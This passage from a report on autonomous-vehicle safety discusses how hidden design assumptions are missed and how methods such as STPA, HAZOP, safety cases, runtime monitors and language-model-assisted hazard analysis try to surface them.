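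This works only if unfamiliar objects get low scores. A network that has never seen a horse may still give it a 9 for "motorcycle", and the repair then does nothing. In practice, researchers train the model to tell unknown objects from background. ORE, an early attempt, recalled only 3.4 per cent of the new classes in CODA. The *CODE* result suggests that newer methods are much better, but they still produce false alarms. *SAFe* reduced the false positive rate on PANIC, another benchmark of road anomalies, by 11.9 percentage points, so there was still much room for improvement in 2026.

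The prediction module also needs a way to handle objects with the new label. In 2018, Uber's software had a class for unknown objects but treated everything in it as stationary.

### Filled space before names

Occupancy prediction reverses the usual order. The model divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that each contains something. A second estimate, if the designers want one, gives the class of whatever is there. For a cube in the middle of the horse, the two might combine like this:

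P(motorcycle) = P(filled) × P(motorcycle, if filled) = 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88

The second factor is badly wrong, but a planner that avoids filled cubes uses only the 0.98. It will not hit the horse, though it may predict the horse's next movement poorly.

The software that searched for CODA's scenes worked on a similar principle, since it grouped lidar points before identifying them. On the German scenes, which the researchers had picked without using it, it found 44.9 per cent of the large objects at 50 per cent overlap. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found 8.3 per cent. The gap is wide, although the search software had the advantage of using lidar as well as camera images.

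More recent evidence also suggests that models locate objects better than they name them. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) tested seven detectors that estimate an object's 3D position from a single camera, and attributed most failures to vocabulary rather than geometry. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026), which uses Waymo and nuScenes data, describes a method that finds boxes without regard to class and names their contents separately. Both papers concern boxes rather than the cubes used in occupancy prediction, so their support for occupancy prediction is indirect.

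Occupancy prediction also has limits. If the cubes are 40 cm wide, a chain 1 cm thick takes up about 0.05 per cent of each cube it passes through, and someone has to decide whether such a cube counts as filled. Harmless steam fills many cubes, floodwater looks like road surface, and the closed lane behind a row of cones is empty. The method would have helped most with the pole and perhaps the towed pickup, and not at all with the signals on a school bus.

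### Labels in ordinary language

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text. It turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the phrase describes the image. This lets an engineer look for horses without first collecting and labeling thousands of pictures of them. The engineer types "a person riding a horse", and the model compares that phrase with each part of the scene.

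This can improve the detection of unexpected objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) used this approach to raise average precision on the Fishyscapes images of small road objects from 46.0, the score of the method it built on, to 69.5. It also gained 6.4 points on the street-scene part of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

But someone still has to write the phrases, and the list covers only what that person thought of, although it is much easier to extend than a label set. If the model chooses among a dozen phrases by softmax, the earlier calculation applies unchanged, with phrases in place of classes. *OV3D-Bench* found that results depended on how detailed the phrase was, and pointed out that the categories a detector will encounter in use are not known in advance. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reached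 its best Fishyscapes score, 75.01, only after the researchers added text prompts for unexpected objects.

### Driving models without a list

An end-to-end model doesn't use a list of object classes, such as cars and pedestrians, chosen by engineers. It takes in sensor data and produces a path, and it learns mainly by imitating recorded human driving. If the drivers in the recordings steered around horses, the model can learn to do so without a class called "horse". Some versions build on a vision-language model, which can also describe the scene in words.

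Supporters conclude that such models remove the designer's ontology. Their argument is good, because no team can list everything, as the CODA paper acknowledges. As described in the first section, a missing class amounts to a prior of zero, whereas a model trained on a wide range of images gives the horse at least a small prior.

Critics reply that the assumptions move into the choice of data, reward and evaluation, where they are harder to see. The wheelchair study supports this claim for data. The COCO and Cityscapes models both had the class "person", but one scored five times as high as the other on real wheelchair users. The difference came from which images had been collected, so nobody could have found it by reading the label set.

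An invented example shows how the training goal can contain an assumption. Suppose a model learns from a million recorded drives by minimising the average squared distance between its path and the human driver's. Ten of the drives include a chain across an entrance, and at each of them the model goes 5 m too far. Those mistakes add

10 × 5² / 1,000,000 = 0.00025 m²

to the average. If the model's typical error on the other drives shrinks from 0.500 m to 0.499 m, the average falls by about 0.001 m², four times as much. Training therefore rewards a millimetre of extra smoothness more than it rewards learning about chains. Engineers can give the ten drives more weight, or add a reward for avoiding collisions, but they first have to know that chains matter. That is a ranking of priorities, much like the one in Waymo's planner, except that no line of code states it.

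Evaluation also involves assumptions, as SegmentMeIfYouCan's dependence on Cityscapes shows. The workshop on road corner cases described in *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) invited papers on end-to-end driving with multimodal models and on the safety, explainability and robustness of such systems, so researchers evidently regard these questions as open.

The critics' point about readability is weaker than it sounds, because a list helps only if somebody reads it with the right question in mind. Cruise's software had four possible impact locations, and anyone who looked could see that "underneath" was not among them. Still, an engineer can read four entries in a few seconds, which is impossible with data from a million drives.

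Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the critics' claim that assumptions remain after the list of objects is removed. It also supports the narrower but valuable claim that models can now often find objects nobody listed. How far this carries over to driving is uncertain, because these benchmarks measure how accurately a model marks objects with boxes or pixels, and a model can mark a horse correctly and still drive too close to it. A developer who wants the benefit of an end-to-end model without relying only on its training can run a separate occupancy check on the path it proposes. The check would stop the car for a horse or a pole, but it would let the car drive between two cones into an empty lane.

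## Methods for finding unstated assumptions

A team has no reason to add a check for closed lanes to an occupancy model until it notices that its design treats empty road as open to traffic. Safety engineers have several procedures for finding such assumptions. Some start from the design, before any vehicle moves, and others from what vehicles do in service.

### From hazard to test with STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component may have worked as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that STPA can help anticipate.

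Suppose a company runs robots that carry groceries along pavements at 1.5 m/s and cross roads only at marked crossings. Its map joins the crossings with lines, and each line stands for a pavement. (The company and its figures are inventions.)

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazard is a robot in the carriageway where drivers don't expect one. Analysts then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the robot must stay out of the carriageway except at crossings. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to mention causes at this stage, because naming one makes others easier to overlook.

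The second step is to draw a control structure, a diagram showing who commands what and what information comes back. Each controller has a process model, the beliefs it uses to choose commands.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the operations centre | Set a route, stop | Position on the map, battery level | The robot is on the pavement because its dot is on the line |
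| Navigation computer | Drive forward, steer, brake | Cameras, wheel speed, satellite position | The pavement continues to the next crossing |

The diagram already shows that the staff can stop the robot but would receive nothing to tell them that it had left the pavement.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for contexts in which it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for "drive forward":

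| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The computer does not drive forward when the robot is halfway over a crossing |
| Giving the command | It drives forward when the pavement has ended and the next surface is carriageway |
| Wrong time or order | It starts over a crossing just before the signal changes |
| Wrong duration | It stops driving forward while the rear wheels are still in the road |

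In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe action could happen. For the second row, suppose that builders have closed 40 metres of pavement beside a driveway, where the kerb drops to road level. The computer detects the barrier and steers around it as it would any other obstacle. The map still shows pavement, and the wheels register no drop. Every part works as specified, but the robot rolls into the road because its process model has the pavement continuing past the barrier. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, similarly traces a spacecraft's unsafe engine command to an incorrect process model. Analysts also look for correct commands that don't have the intended effect, such as when a robot brakes on a wet slope but slides off the kerb.

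The team can now write down the assumption in the notation of the first section:

- R: the robot stays out of the carriageway except at crossings.
- S: the robot follows the mapped pavement and steers around obstacles.
- K: between any two crossings on a mapped route, at least 1.2 m of pavement is open.

K includes a width so that someone can test K with a tape measure. The team should also record which functions rely on K, in this case the route planner and the obstacle rule.

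One repair is a new constraint on the computer, which may drive forward only if its sensors confirm pavement for at least the stopping distance. With half a second to react and braking at 1.5 m/s², that is

1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.5 m

For the test, the team uses a barrier to close a pavement beside a dropped kerb and leaves the robot's map unchanged. The robot passes if it stops before the road and calls for help. The team repeats the test in the dark and with tape instead of the barrier. It also runs the test on open pavement to count needless stops.

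Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, but that claim doesn't extend to the contexts in which an action is unsafe. For the second row, an analyst has to ask when driving forward would be unsafe, and one who has only known continuous pavements could write "when a pedestrian is in the way" and stop there. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge in the handbook that a control structure does not usually capture purely geometric relationships, such as how close two things are. STPA is therefore better at finding a false belief behind a command, or missing feedback, than at finding an unexpected position, such as that of the woman under the Cruise car.

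### Guide words and triggering conditions

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a systematic examination of a planned or existing process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. A team takes one statement of what should happen and applies a fixed list of guide words to it. For "the pavement continues to the next crossing", the results might be:

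| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The pavement ends at a grass verge |
| More | It opens into a square with no edges to follow |
| Less | Scaffolding narrows it to 60 cm |
| As well as | Café tables stand on it |
| Part of | One half is wet concrete |
| Reverse | The robot turns back and finds the pavement closed behind it |
| Other than | The mapped line is a private drive |

A newcomer using HAZOP could think of the missing pavement within a minute, because "no" is the first guide word on the list. But someone has to write an assumption down before anyone can apply a guide word to it, so HAZOP works well for finding the ways a known assumption can fail and poorly for finding unstated ones. A team can combine HAZOP with STPA by applying the guide words to every belief in STPA's process models.

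*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* summarises clause 7 of ISO 21448 as calling for developers to identify gaps in the function and the conditions that trigger them, and clause 8 as covering the modifications that follow. Engineers who know a component's weaknesses can look for places where those weaknesses matter. For example, if they know that the robot's camera confuses pavement asphalt with road asphalt, they can look for places where nothing else separates the two, such as a dropped kerb. Engineers who have a good list of operating conditions can also go through it and ask what each condition, such as snow, would do to each component.

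The same framework partly automates the search. It turns terms such as "occlusion", "clutter" and "narrow passage" into layouts on a grid and runs them in a simulator. Each scenario file, with its measured results, is repeatable evidence that the developer has tested that condition. Like the scenario generators described earlier, the framework is limited to the terms in its vocabulary. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a method that generates tests by combining parameters, because the method relies on experts to choose them.

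### Attaching a check to each assumption

An assumption can be true when a team writes it down and become false later. RAND, an American research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning in the late 1980s to help the US Army plan under uncertainty. Planners list the assumptions that a plan relies on and pick out those that could fail within the plan's lifetime. They define signposts, which are events that indicate an assumption is weakening. They also define shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails.

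The robot company could shape events by paying the city to notify it of pavement closures. It could hedge by keeping a van ready to collect stranded robots. A signpost might be the announcement of a gas-main replacement programme that would close pavements all over town.

Leveson adapted the idea to engineering as assumption-based leading indicators. In the handbook's terms, such an indicator is a warning sign that an assumption is broken, dangerously weak or changing in validity, and a signpost is an event that triggers a check. The team records four things for each indicator. For the robot they might be:

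- Assumption: at least 1.2 m of pavement is open between crossings on every mapped route.
- How to check it: robots log each missing pavement, and a person walks a random sample of routes.
- When to check it: daily for the logs, monthly for the walks, and before the company enters a new district.
- What to do if it is false: close the route that day, and review the obstacle rule if more than one stretch in 1,000 is closed.

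The last item is easy to neglect. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers judged in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The designers of the company's next plant still treated the catalyst as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

The 2002 midair collision over Überlingen involved assumptions that no longer held. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system expected pilots to follow its instructions whenever they conflicted with the controller's. They also assumed that airlines would train pilots to do this and that two controllers would be on duty. According to the handbook, the night shift had worked with one controller for some time, and the airline had long failed to provide the training. Checking either the staffing or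 the training would have given a warning before the collision.

Leading indicators can't reveal an assumption that is missing from the list. The handbook suggests places to look for missing assumptions, including any number in a system's requirements. For example, the collision-avoidance system had to handle 24 aircraft within five nautical miles because its designers expected traffic density to stay below that level for 20 years.

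### Challenging a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends that manufacturers and operators each submit one to the regulator. People who write such an argument may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, counters this by requiring them to search for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters, and to answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt.

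Suppose the robot company claims that its robots stay out of the carriageway, and offers 2,000 km of trials without an entry as evidence. A defeater can attack three different parts of the argument:

- The claim: a robot will enter the road where builders have closed the pavement beside a dropped kerb.
- The evidence: the log records an entry only if the map marks the robot's position as road, so a mapping error would hide one.
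- The step from evidence to claim: the trials took place in winter, when the city closes few pavements.

The second and third come from asking how the evidence could exist if the claim were false, so they could reveal an assumption even to somebody who has never imagined a closed pavement. But searching for defeaters does not replace hazard analysis. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, cite a warning to this effect from Graydon. He found that people have begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions as well as for flaws in reasoning.

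UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, gives developers lists of prompts rather than prescribing a design. The developer writes a safety case that responds to the prompts. Some are mandatory, but for many of the others the developer may explain why they do not apply. A prompt about temporary changes to the travel surface, for instance, would lead the robot team to consider closed pavements even if none of them had ever seen one. The lists are useful mainly because they contain lessons from other people's past failures. They are weakest for a new kind of product, and a hurried team can answer a prompt in one sentence without investigating it.

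The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, whether or not anybody has been hurt. Suppose the robot company claims fewer than one entry into the road per 10,000 km. Even if the true rate were one per 10,000 km, four or more entries in that distance would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so four entries are good evidence against the claim. Supporting the claim takes longer, because by the 3/*p* rule for scenario libraries, the company needs about 30,000 km without an entry to be 95 per cent confident.

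Indicators for lower-level claims produce results sooner. If robots cover 5,000 stretches of pavement a day, the company can test the claim "no more than one stretch in 1,000 is closed" within days. But the measurement must not rely on the assumption being tested. A robot that uses its map to decide whether it is on pavement will report no closures, so the company needs another source of data, such as video reviewed by people or complaints from residents.

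### Discovery from operation

Near-miss review extends the search to errors that happened to cause no harm. HORIBA MIRA recommends recording a failure when, for example, a vehicle does not detect a pedestrian who never steps into its path, because testers then need fewer coincidences to uncover a flaw. In the case of the pole in the alley, someone who reviewed the damage scores could have found the error on the first pass, without waiting for a collision. Reviewers still need a way to tell that the vehicle was wrong, and they will probably miss an error that matches their own beliefs.

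A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a condition while the vehicle drives. Like ODD monitoring, it can check only what the sensors measure, and most monitors cover assumptions already written down. A monitor that checks prediction errors can also reveal unstated ones. It records where the software predicts each object will be one second later, then compares that with where the object actually was. Such a monitor could have flagged that the towed pickup in Phoenix was not moving as predicted, without needing a category for towed vehicles. It can't detect a false assumption that involves no prediction about movement, such as the assumption that an empty lane is open.

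Engineers can also run two models side by side and review the scenes on which they disagree. Suppose that each model misses a share *m* of obstacles and that both miss a share *j*. The share that only one of them misses is

2*m* − 2*j*

If each of two models misses 10 per cent of hazards and their errors are independent, both miss the same 1 per cent and they disagree on 18 per cent. If they were trained on the same labels, both might miss the same 8 per cent, and they would disagree on only 4 per cent. Less disagreement can therefore mean that the models have improved or that they have started to make the same mistakes. Comparing them can reveal an assumption that only one model's training contains, but not one that both share, because the models will then agree on the same wrong answer.

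Engineers use search-based testing to find failures in simulation. They choose which parameters to vary, such as kerb height and barrier position, and define a score for how close the robot came to danger. An algorithm runs some scenarios, keeps the worst and varies them. After a few thousand runs, the results might show that the robot enters the road only where the kerb is lower than 2 cm and the barrier leaves a gap of more than 70 cm on the road side. Nobody has to guess that combination, but the algorithm can't vary a parameter that the simulator lacks. The score also contains an assumption about what counts as danger. For example, if it counts only collisions, a robot that rolls along an empty road gets a perfect result.

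A company also has to change what it tests based on what it learns in service. Song and colleagues proposed a testing loop in which results from operation help determine which scenarios to test next. They derived the loop from their nine interviews and have not reported a trial of it.

### How well the analyses work

In the STPA Handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including fault tree analysis and HAZOP. They report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. The handbook gives no numbers, and Leveson and Thomas teach and promote the method, which weakens this evidence.

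Other researchers have reported more modest results. In 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to three systems, including anti-lock brakes. The students derived more kinds of software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it. In 2019, Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on one forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the two gave similar results. It is plausible that STPA is better at finding software problems, since it is meant for that, but the claim that it costs less looks doubtful for a team new to the method.

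None of these comparisons can measure what every method missed, because nobody has the full list of hazards. Even the quality of a single finding can be hard to agree on. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed ratings that two safety experts had given to 171 defeaters, which a language model had produced for two safety cases. One case concerned a car's cruise control and the other the machine protection system of CERN's particle collider. The experts marked three parts of each defeater from 0 to 2: what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

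κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative figure is less alarming than it looks, because both experts gave most of the cruise-control explanations the top mark, so chance alone would produce 57 per cent agreement. The experts agreed on 56 per cent. But they disagreed on 33 of 75 explanations, so which doubts a team takes seriously can depend on the reviewer.

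Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the rating, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect score is 1. But they trained the software on cases where the two experts had agreed, so the score measures how well it matches those experts' ratings, not whether a defeater identifies a real flaw.

### Language models as hazard analysts

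Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, which makes it an obvious job for a language model. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial, tested nine models on hazard analyses from the car industry. Its dataset has 3,000 cases, 1,000 of them kept for testing, and all concern a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses under ISO 26262. For each case, they rated how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well people could control it. A table in the standard converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

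The models nearly always named the right people at risk. They were much worse at naming the integrity level, where the best F1 score, averaged over the levels, was 0.261. A few simple rules written by the researchers scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The missed hazards are more worrying than the average. When the models saw three worked examples, they gave a QM rating to 14.9 per cent of the cases that needed a level from A to C. This rose to 41.0 per cent when the researchers also had them write out their reasoning first. Accuracy alone would not have shown this problem, since one model's accuracy rose from 23.7 to 53.3 per cent with written reasoning, probably because QM is the correct rating for so many of the cases.

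Wu and colleagues also found that the models left out context such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. In one example, the engineers described a collision on a downhill road with a vehicle 33 m ahead, while the model's description had a straight road and no distance. The scenario summary doesn't mention a slope either, so the model's input may explain part of the error. Wu and colleagues state that models generally describe hazardous events well, but the best score for matching the engineers' chain of causes was 0.200 out of 1. Leaving out context is a serious fault when looking for unstated assumptions, because they are often about the context.

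False hazards were the larger problem in a HAZOP trial. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, yet only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote 34.3 scenarios per worksheet, so even if 37 per cent were valid, an engineer would have to check all of them to find about 13 worth keeping.

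Results for STPA are mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out the analysis alone and found that neither used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, reported high accuracy on individual STPA tasks, which they checked against analyses of real systems. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, which deals with taking apart car batteries, reports a hazard recall of 92 for GPT-4.1 with access to reference documents and a structured database. Smaller tasks and better reference material probably explain much of the difference. Recall is measured against a list of known hazards, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find hazards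 nobody has listed.

A tool's structure can make up for some of a model's lapses. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action for every command. The model must fill the slot or explain why that kind does not apply. Runs with models from five vendors still produced lists of 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. The lists were also hard to compare. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models only because they used different names for the same controller.

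All these scores are for particular models, the newest from 2026, and later models may do better. Their effect on the engineers who use them may be harder to remove. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an engineer who starts from a model's list searches less widely because the list frames what counts as a hazard, checking it takes time, and the engineer is less confident about anything not on it. Managers may also shorten the schedule, and in Siddique's theory these effects multiply.

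Suppose an engineer working alone would find 60 per cent of the hazards and the model 50 per cent, independently of each other. (These figures are invented.) If they work separately and combine their lists, they find

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent

If the engineer starts from the model's list, and each of the first three effects reduces the engineer's effectiveness by 20 per cent, the engineer finds 0.6 × 0.8³, or about 31 per cent, and the engineer and model together find 65 per cent. If managers also halve the engineer's effectiveness by cutting the time allowed, the total falls to 58 per cent, less than the 60 per cent the engineer would find alone.

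Siddique did not test this on safety engineers, and the paper's figure of 60 to 70 per cent of effort going into checking is an estimate. But the theory draws on a good deal of research into how people rely on automation, including a field experiment with 758 consultants in which those who had AI help did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Doing the human analysis first adds little work, so it is a sensible precaution even on this evidence.

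### Listing what nobody has imagined

A team using a desk-based method cannot list what it has not imagined, so any single list of assumptions it makes will be missing the dangerous ones. No procedure can show that a list is complete, and a team that has filled in every row of an STPA table may be more confident than it should be.

Structured prompts can help people find some unstated assumptions because what people imagine depends on what they are asked. Few people asked to "list your assumptions" would write that pavements are continuous, but many would think of a pavement that ends if given the guide word "no". The student experiment supports this to some extent, since the same people found different things with different methods, but it did not test whether they found assumptions that experienced engineers had missed.

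Outside reviewers help if their blind spots differ from the team's. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular assumption about pavements. If four reviewers work independently, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will notice it. But if all four have lived only in cities with continuous pavements, each one's chance may be close to zero, and a fifth with the same background would add almost nothing. Someone who pushes a pram through a town full of roadworks might notice the assumption at once.

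Two independent teams can even estimate how much both have missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 assumptions between them, so an estimated five remain. This estimate is too low if the teams share a background, because they will tend to find and miss the same assumptions. Direct evidence that outsiders help find unstated assumptions in driving is mostly anecdotal. For example, the Austin school district's bus cameras recorded violations that Waymo's explanation did not cover.

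To draw on local knowledge, HORIBA MIRA recommends that an operator's safety case name the actual route and review its particular hazards, and that much of the testing take place there. Under its proposals, a company that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. The reasoning is sound, because residents know which underpass floods and which alley has poles in it. But the report gives no measurements of how well the practice works. Local knowledge also goes out of date, and residents can't warn about software weaknesses they have never heard of.

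Field data has the best support because it does not depend on anyone having imagined the event. Waymo, for example, found the first known school bus event through its own monitoring. However, the event has to happen first, often near the public, and somebody has to recognise it in the log. A company can reduce these drawbacks by starting at low speed on a few routes and reviewing near misses from the first day.
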